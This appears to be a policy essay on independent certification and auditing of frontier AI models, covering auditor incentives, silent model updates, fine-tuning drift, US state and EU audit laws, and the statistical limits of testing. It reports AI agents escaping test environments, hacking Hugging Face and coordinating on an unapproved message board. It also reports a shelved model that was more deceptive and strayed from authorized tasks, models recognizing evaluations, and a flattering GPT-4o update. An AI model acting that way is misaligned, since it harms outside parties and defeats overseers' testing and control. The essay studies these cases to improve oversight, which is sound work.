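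Certification failures often have better explanations than vendors paying the certifiers. The ImageCast X may have passed because the standard was too narrow. Poor work more likely explains why laboratories missed the ROCA flaw, since there is no sign that they did so to please Infineon. It also more likely explains the missing test records at Ciber, the voting-machine laboratory. eClinicalWorks allegedly deceived its certifier. New York's DNA laboratory had no outside customer to please, but it was judging its own program. Paying a different tester would have helped only if that tester had known about the change that the laboratory did not report.

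### Assigning and paying examiners centrally

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can choose one, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials like this one. J-PAL's description of the statewide system doesn't mention repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses. If Gujarat left them out, the results could be weaker than in the trial. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the full package costs about $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, so the extra checks would probably be worth paying for.

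India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment of auditors into national rules for environmental audits. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Their list of auditors' duties still includes audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit, so a company might still be able to choose its own auditor unless the guidelines prevent this.

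Europe kept its paid certifiers but supervised them more closely. Reforms brought more cross-checking between countries and higher standards, and the number of certifiers, known as notified bodies, fell from 81 to 56, according to The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests*. That may have removed some of the weakest, but makers could still choose among the rest. For car inspections, Barahona and colleagues would go further and give each area a single inspection firm, chosen by public tender, or assign each driver to a firm and charge those who want to switch. Relying on a single certifier would be riskier for software than for cars, because every product would depend on the same people to notice a new kind of flaw.

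For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each developer. Central fee collection and assignment are two of the four parts of the Gujarat package. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, and the Chilean evidence suggests that this choice is the more important problem.

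But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Congress could make participation compulsory, or large customers could insist on it. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent of politics, which is part of the proposal's case for leaving the audits to private firms under government supervision. Even so, whoever controls the clearinghouse could favor some developers when assigning auditors.

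Random assignment of auditors would need some changes to work for AI. A pollution auditor can learn what to measure at a new plant in a day, while an AI auditor may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. For complex clients, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time. There may also be too few qualified firms at first for random assignment to make much difference.

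Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. A chimney has a true level of soot that a second team can measure ten days later, but two good, honest teams trying to break the same model may find different weaknesses. A clearinghouse could instead give auditors a model with a deliberately planted weakness and see who reported it. This is close to an idea in the economic theory that Duflo and colleagues cite. If the clearinghouse told some auditors that the model came from an important client and presented it to others as an anonymous test, it could also learn whether those who didn't report the weakness lacked the skill to find it or a reason to report it.

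## What an update does to a certificate

Even a skilled and independent auditor can vouch only for the model it examined, and AI companies change their models far more often than manufacturers change voting machines or security chips. The earlier certification schemes handled software changes in four ways, which they sometimes combined.

| Rule | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the certified version | Encryption modules | Users keep running software with a known flaw because the repaired version has no certificate yet. |
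| Retest each material change | Voting machines, aircraft | The maker presents a large change as a small one, and examiners barely look at it. |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Medical devices with a change control plan | The maker needs a change that nobody foresaw, so the plan doesn't cover it. |
| Retest on a schedule | AIUC-1, privacy seals | The product changes between tests, or the certifier skips one. |

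Retesting material changes requires a definition of "material." The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* defines it strictly. A minor software change can't touch the counting logic or reduce accuracy or security, and a laboratory should be able to check it in less than about 100 hours. The maker proposes that a change is minor, the laboratory decides whether it agrees, and the Commission makes the final decision. In June 2026 the Commission used its process for small changes to approve a new power cord for 17 certified versions of one voting system (Election Assistance Commission, 2026).

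This works because an engineer can usually see which parts of a voting machine a change could affect. Retraining a language model changes numbers it uses for every task, so nobody can tell from a description of the update whether it is minor.

### What can change behind the name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts of an AI service that a company can change without renaming it. The company can retrain the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) or store them less precisely to save money. It can also change the system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message), the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools the model can use, the documents it retrieves, or the rules for routing requests between models.

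DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, but the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to GPT-5 that customers don't get when they buy the model directly from OpenAI. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards sent queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this, but a certificate for Fable 5 would still have needed to cover both models.

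Changes around a model can affect how well it performs even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug then made the tool discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. The third change was a new line in the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

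Anthropic had tested that line for several weeks without seeing any harm. After users complained, it removed parts of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, so a certificate based on API tests would have stayed accurate for them but missed all three problems in Claude Code.

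### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of its tests, but the company withdrew it after a few days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also answers on subjects such as suicide. Staff experts talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in a live comparison with the old version. The results generally looked good, and those users seemed to like the update.

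None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. Users' approval is a poor check on flattery, since many people enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the update, which it thinks probably made the problem worse.

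OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users complained about the tone. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

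An outside certifier running the same tests would have passed the update too. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged flattery, so the tests missed a problem that the standard covered, as with the sixteen drug codes. The speed of the repair is also an argument against freezing AI services. A strict freeze would have blocked Sunday night's emergency change, though it would have allowed OpenAI to return to a certified version on Monday.

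### Differences between versions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders scored harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help. In an earlier run through the API, in mid-August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

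Results for the older ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in how the researchers ran the test is a less likely explanation. But the name they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, indicates to developers that the model behind it may change. They also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app. An auditor who tests only the API may therefore misjudge the product the public uses.

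Dated model names are supposed to prevent such surprises. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time, and calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That claim is too strong for a single experiment by researchers who could not see OpenAI's servers.

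A new name doesn't guarantee a safer model either. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families, and human raters judged how harmful the answers were. Half of the prompts were text only and half included images, and the ranges below cover both kinds.

| Older and newer model | Harmful answers, older | Harmful answers, newer |
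|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 3% | 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |

Elsewhere the paper gives smaller overall increases, 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match these rates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer prompts outright, which may have been partly deliberate, since a model that refuses too much is less useful.

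Updates can also remove dangerous behavior. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested the March, May and June 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May version very often agreed to argue for extreme acts, such as physical violence. In two of the worst categories, the June version did so about 50 percentage points less often. A certificate that tied customers to the May version would have kept the more dangerous model in use.

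### Fine-tuning

Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and 47.5% of its answers included harmful instructions that someone could follow. Another medical version of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so medical fine-tuning does not always do this much damage.

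*JMedEthicBench* (2026) made a similar comparison in Japanese. Medical fine-tuning lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and a larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in UltraMedical, the worst example in the Llama comparison, and declined in three other medical models.

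Differences between tests may explain the disagreement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that became less harmful by one safety test and more harmful by another after it was trained on school mathematics problems. A hospital that fine-tunes a certified model should therefore assume that the certificate no longer applies, but not that the model has become worse.

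A test can also miss a change because of how the model is set up. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, as it normally does, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan recommends testing both ways, since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Both models were small and deliberately damaged, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

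### A five-month test and the releases of 2026

Federal testing of Georgia's patched voting software took 149 days from the date the Election Assistance Commission accepted the application. Suppose a laboratory had taken as long to test each version of Claude Opus, starting on its launch date as listed in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Version | Launched | Replaced | Days as the newest Opus | Certificate arrives |
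|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | April 16 | 70 | July 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | May 28 | 42 | September 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | July 24 | 57 | October 24 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | September 22 | 60 | December 20 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Not by early December | – | February 18, 2027 |

Anthropic would have replaced four of the five versions before their certificates arrived. By the time the certificate for Opus 4.6 arrived in July, two newer versions would have been on sale.

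Starting the tests earlier would hardly solve the problem. To have a certificate ready for the launch of Opus 4.7, the laboratory would have needed the finished model on November 18, 2025, six days before Anthropic launched Opus 4.5. After a two-week test, like the one for Hart's limited update to its voting system, each version would have had 28 to 56 days left as the newest. AIUC-1's quarterly tests would sometimes miss a version. With a test every 91 days, the chance of one falling in the 42 days when Opus 4.7 was the newest is 42/91, or about 46%.

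A model can remain available after it is replaced, though. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises to keep Opus 4.6 available until at least February 5, 2027, and to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring any public model. A customer who waited for the July certificate could therefore have used the certified version for at least seven months, but without the improvements in its successors, including any security fixes. That could be a reasonable trade-off for a bank with a narrow, well-tested use.

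### What could trigger a retest

A new version identifier is the easiest trigger for a retest, because software can detect it automatically. But it would have missed the changes to Claude Code, and it would require a full retest after an update that changed almost nothing.

Another option is to measure how much the behavior has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and recording what each one does, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift is the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

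D = requests with a different outcome / all requests

If 60 out of 2,000 outcomes differ, D is 3%. Some of those differences may not come from the update, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Kaplan cites a study in which single versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The tester should therefore run the old version twice first. If the outcomes of those two runs differ on 50 of the 2,000 requests, an update that produces 60 differences may have changed very little.

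*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed every test, but the model's attempt the next day failed one. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the service, but ordinary variation could also explain a single failure.

Even a carefully measured D can miss important changes. It would probably have missed the GPT-4o problem, because the model answered the same requests before and after the update, but its answers became more flattering. *RADE* recommends scoring the content of answers separately for this reason. Averages can also hide changes in individual traits. In Kaplan's preliminary run, two of seven traits shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move.

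Giving a model a new tool or use should trigger a retest, even if its answers stay the same. An agent that drafts refund letters can embarrass a company, but one that can also issue the refunds can cost the company money. The FDA likewise requires a new submission for a new intended use.

Abraham and Bucknall would make the required response depend on what an update changes. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full evaluation, a smaller drift in behavior would require updated documents, and a new prompt, filter or tool would require public notice within a fixed time. This would avoid months of testing for every edited prompt. But public notice alone would not have revealed that Anthropic's word limit hurt coding, so a short automatic test for each new prompt, filter or tool would also be useful. Developers might learn to pass a fixed set of questions, so Abraham and Bucknall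 suggest rotating them or keeping some secret.

A certificate can also need review when only the threats have changed. Under its manual, the Commission can order a retest of an unchanged voting system if new threats make the original tests inadequate. But the retest would still use the federal guidelines, which reportedly didn't cover the ImageCast X's flaws.

### Checking which version is running

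The buyer of a certified AI service also needs to know that it is getting the version that passed. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine use version names, and seven publish safety figures. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 uses the name gpt-5-thinking, while customers request gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API. These findings are not evidence that developers are swapping models.

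For voting machines, the Commission relies partly on hashes, short codes calculated from files. Changing a file almost always changes its hash, so officials can compare hashes to check whether the installed software matches the certified copy. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other companies could do the same. But unless someone inspects the servers, the customer has to trust the host to report the right hash. The hash also has to cover the whole service, not just the weights.

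Buyers can instead try to recognize a model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a good test must catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, even if the provider tries to evade detection, without accusing honest providers. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several existing methods compare the service with the claimed model in a single setup, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt can appear to have switched models. This false alarm may be useful to a buyer relying on a certificate, since the certificate might not cover the new prompt.

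Customers also have little control over the conditions of such a test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they usually see only a fixed interface and can't read the provider's logs. In October 2026, a new version of Anthropic's API removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Testers using that version therefore need to repeat each question more often to tell a real change from random variation.

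A buyer can still ask for a fixed version name, keep a private set of test requests, and rerun them regularly to compare the answers with those recorded when the certificate was new. The contract should require notice of changes to prompts, filters and routing, because such changes may not alter the version name. It should also explicitly permit the testing, since six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

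## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

A customer can rerun its own test requests. An auditor with enough access could also see what a customer can't, including how a developer guards its models and what the developer's agents do inside the company. As of early December 2026, six large AI companies have promised to hire one, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California is working out who should count as an independent verifier, and the European Commission can examine models itself.

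### What companies have promised and what the law requires

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, the large ones | No | Yes |
| What the examiner assesses | Whether the company's controls work | Compliance with the law's section on safety plans | Whatever the client commissions | The model, and the company's compliance |
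| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The company | The company | The Commission |
| Standard | None named | The law and the company's own plan | Criteria for examiners, due by 2028 | The Act |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public and state officials, with redactions | The law leaves this open | The Commission |
| First date | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 | Commission's enforcement powers began August 2, 2026 |

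President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Each company is to run controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, and have an internal team check them. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work. The reports go to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

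The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on December 3. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, they will hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Each company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to set the standards for the controls being audited. The auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own advice. The board committees only "aim" to meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

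Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the firm would probably benefit from rules that favored accredited auditors. But the White House's published deadlines don't address the objection.

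#### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing power than that would not be covered.

From 2028, the Act requires these developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

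The yearly audit covers only the section of the Act that contains this duty. That section also requires reports on new models and summaries of the risks from using models internally. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly than the text does, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

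The Act lists ten subjects for the safety plan but sets no maximum level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so one with a vague plan may do better in an audit than a rival with a demanding one. Publishing the plans should help, because critics can read and compare them.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, and evidence from other industries suggests that this is the bigger problem. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but its audit rules don't require accreditation.

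The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. This protects secrets but could leave the auditor with little proof if the developer disputes a finding. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Officials may therefore have to decide whether a redaction is justified without seeing the text it removes.

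The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. For the biggest developers, the embarrassment of a bad report probably matters more than either fine.

#### California and other states

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1.

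SB 813 creates a form of accreditation for examiners of AI developers. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Every year it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the state, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

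Developers may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard the state has identified will be relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. This could encourage careful companies to pay for a serious audit, or less careful ones to look for the most lenient verifier on the list.

According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a companion California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering an audit. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. DLA Piper describes a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee auditors. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law required audits at least as strict.

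#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can examine a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the model's source code or access through its programming interface. The Commission checks for compliance with the Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

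Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The Commission has barely used its new powers, but it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, according to a December 4 Reuters report that cited Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, Europe's arrangement, the strongest of the four, doesn't cover some of the most worrying incidents so far.

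### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents coordinated on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third was from Redwood Research, working with METR on contract. Their inquiry is the best-documented example of what an outside evaluator can do when no law guarantees access.

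The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which carries the opening of METR's report. OpenAI had originally planned for two days but invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. The decision to extend the inquiry was OpenAI's each time.

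OpenAI could also redact the report. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but its investigators knew what had been removed. A similar statement from the auditor would be useful in the Illinois audits, where the developer explains its own redactions.

The inquiry used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to Stan. A Common Criteria evaluation also costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but METR's figure covers only model use, not the investigators' time. The model they used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The inquiry covered a single incident, and a yearly audit of everything a developer does with its agents could need far more computing.

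METR also does broader work on similar terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR unpublished information and models to test. METR combined these with the companies' published safety reports and its own tests of public models.

### Depending on the company under examination

An evaluator has good reasons to accept a developer's help. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model or to records of what it did. Free credits are also less tempting than a fee, since an evaluator can only spend them on running the developer's models. The credits probably cost OpenAI much less than $400,000 to supply. If METR had refused them, it would have had to use other funds or run a smaller inquiry, and the public would probably have learned less.

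But even if no money changes hands, an organization that exists to study frontier models can do little if developers stop giving it access. It therefore has a reason to phrase its criticism gently or postpone awkward questions. The experiments on auditors' pay don't directly test this kind of dependence, though the concern is the same. There is no sign that dependence on access changed METR's conclusions about OpenAI.

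OpenAI's control over the scope of the inquiry may matter more than any wish the investigators had to please the company. OpenAI decided how long they could stay, what data they received and how much computing power they could use. An honest evaluator with two days and incomplete data can miss the main problem but might find it after six days.

If the investigators relied on a related model to read the agents' records, it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots or treated as normal some behavior that another model would have flagged. A rival company's model would be good for a second check, but OpenAI might not want to send its confidential records to a competitor. OpenAI could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though the best of those models are some months behind.

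From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to some of the access that now depends on developers' goodwill. But the Act doesn't mention computing credits, and an auditor with no budget to run the model would have to work mostly from documents. The state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could in principle fund auditors' computing the same way, but that would need a change to the Act.

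### Where the older schemes don't fit

Certifiers of aircraft software start from requirements and can trace each one to a piece of code and a test. A frontier model has no complete specification. OpenAI publishes guidelines on how its models should behave, but nobody can list the correct response to every request, and many requests have no single correct response.

Code coverage, the usual measure of whether software has been tested enough, doesn't work for language models either. For the most safety-critical aircraft software, testers must show that their tests exercised every condition in the code. A language model runs much the same code whether someone asks for a soup recipe or a nerve agent, and the difference is in the numbers the code processes. A few dozen ordinary questions could therefore exercise nearly all the code while showing almost nothing about how the model answers dangerous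 ones.

A frontier model also has no single intended use. The FDA could set a limit for a program that finds misplaced feeding tubes because it knew who would use the program and what a mistake would mean. A hospital, a law firm and a criminal may all use the same frontier model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse these systems, and that experts don't agree on the key risks. A certificate for one agent doing one job, such as AIUC-1, avoids much of this difficulty but leaves out most of what the underlying model can do.

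The older schemes also mostly examine a product before its maker sells it, which can be too late for a frontier model. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A rule requiring a certificate before release would not have applied to that model.

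OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, so some of the damage to others came from tests meant to find out whether the models were dangerous. An auditor therefore needs to examine how a developer isolates its tests as well as what the tests find.

Illinois lawmakers anticipated some of this. A developer's safety plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. But the hack might not have counted as a critical safety incident under the Act. Most of the definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether a secret message board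 qualifies.

### What 5,000 clean tests leave open

If an auditor accepts these difficulties and tests the model many times without seeing a failure, how high could its failure rate still be?

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one use. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. By the usual convention, this is the rate at which a perfect score would happen 5% of the time:

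(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 6,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day in 10 million uses |
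|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits. A model that passed 5,000 tests might never fail, but the tests can't rule out thousands of failures a day.

Whether 6,000 failures matter depends on what they are. A 0.06% failure rate would be excellent for a chatbot whose failures are wrong opening times, but if an agent's failures are break-ins to another company's computers, even one a day is far too many. Ruling out a rate higher than that would take 30 million tests without a failure. At one test a second, they would take 347 days, several times as long as any recent version of Claude Opus remained the newest. A developer could run the tests in parallel, but something would still have to judge 30 million answers, and its mistakes would soon outnumber the failures it was looking for.

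Aircraft makers can't rely on testing alone either. To show that a hazardous failure happens no more than once in ten million flight hours, a maker would need about 30 million hours without one, far longer than anyone flies a prototype. Engineers instead analyze the design, work out how each part could fail and add backups. This analysis can go badly wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but researchers can't yet do anything comparable for the inside of a frontier model.

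### Why real tests are worth less than their number

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Neither is true of most AI evaluations.

Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many versions of each by changing the names, wording or details. If a model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well. Suppose the 5,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios with 100 versions each, and the model always treats the versions of a scenario alike. The auditor then has only 50 independent results, so the limit on the failure rate is 3/50, or 6%, which would allow 600,000 failures a day. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and the auditor may not know how many independent results they provide.

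The testers also invent the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from what users will do. Attackers choose their requests deliberately, and one who finds a prompt that works can reuse it many times and share it with others, so a weakness that ordinary users would almost never encounter can quickly become a common failure.

Developers may also have trained the model on questions like those in the test. This can happen without cheating, because public test questions and discussions of them are widely available online, and a company that finds a failure will naturally train the model to avoid it. The model then does better on that kind of question than on dangers nobody has thought to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

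### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often recognize evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Software built to pass a known test similarly undermined health records certification, but its makers designed it that way deliberately, whereas a model may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it.

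If an unsound model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, it will pass about as often as a sound one, and the buyer will learn almost nothing from a pass. Extra tests don't help, because the model can detect those too. However, some models that detect these signs may behave just as well without them. To find out, evaluators can compare test results with records of real use, which only the developer or its customers can supply.

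The opposite mistake, treating a real company's computers as part of an exercise, is also dangerous because a model may attack them as though that were allowed. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorization after reaching the internet from evaluation environments.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's own tests caught a serious problem in 2026 without any certificate. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later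 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This case supports internal testing. OpenAI's staff knew the model, had full access and could act within weeks. The company gave up a planned release, which presumably cost it money. The case also shows that evaluations can catch dangerous behavior, even if they can't establish that a model has none. A single failure is enough to hold back a release, so the limits on what a clean score proves don't apply when a model fails.

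Still, outsiders heard about one model that failed, and they can't tell how many with similar faults passed. The same company had tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it, and it saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. A company can also change its standards when a competitor is about to release something better. And a company that holds a model back from customers may still let its own staff and agents use it, as was the case when the Hugging Face hack occurred.

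An outside auditor would probably have added little to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have confirmed afterwards that OpenAI had applied the standard it claimed, and checked whether the company had also applied it to the models it did release.

### What an auditor can certify now

The claims that an auditor can check most reliably are about the company and its records.

| Claim | How an auditor could check it | Can it be certified now? |
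|---|---|---|
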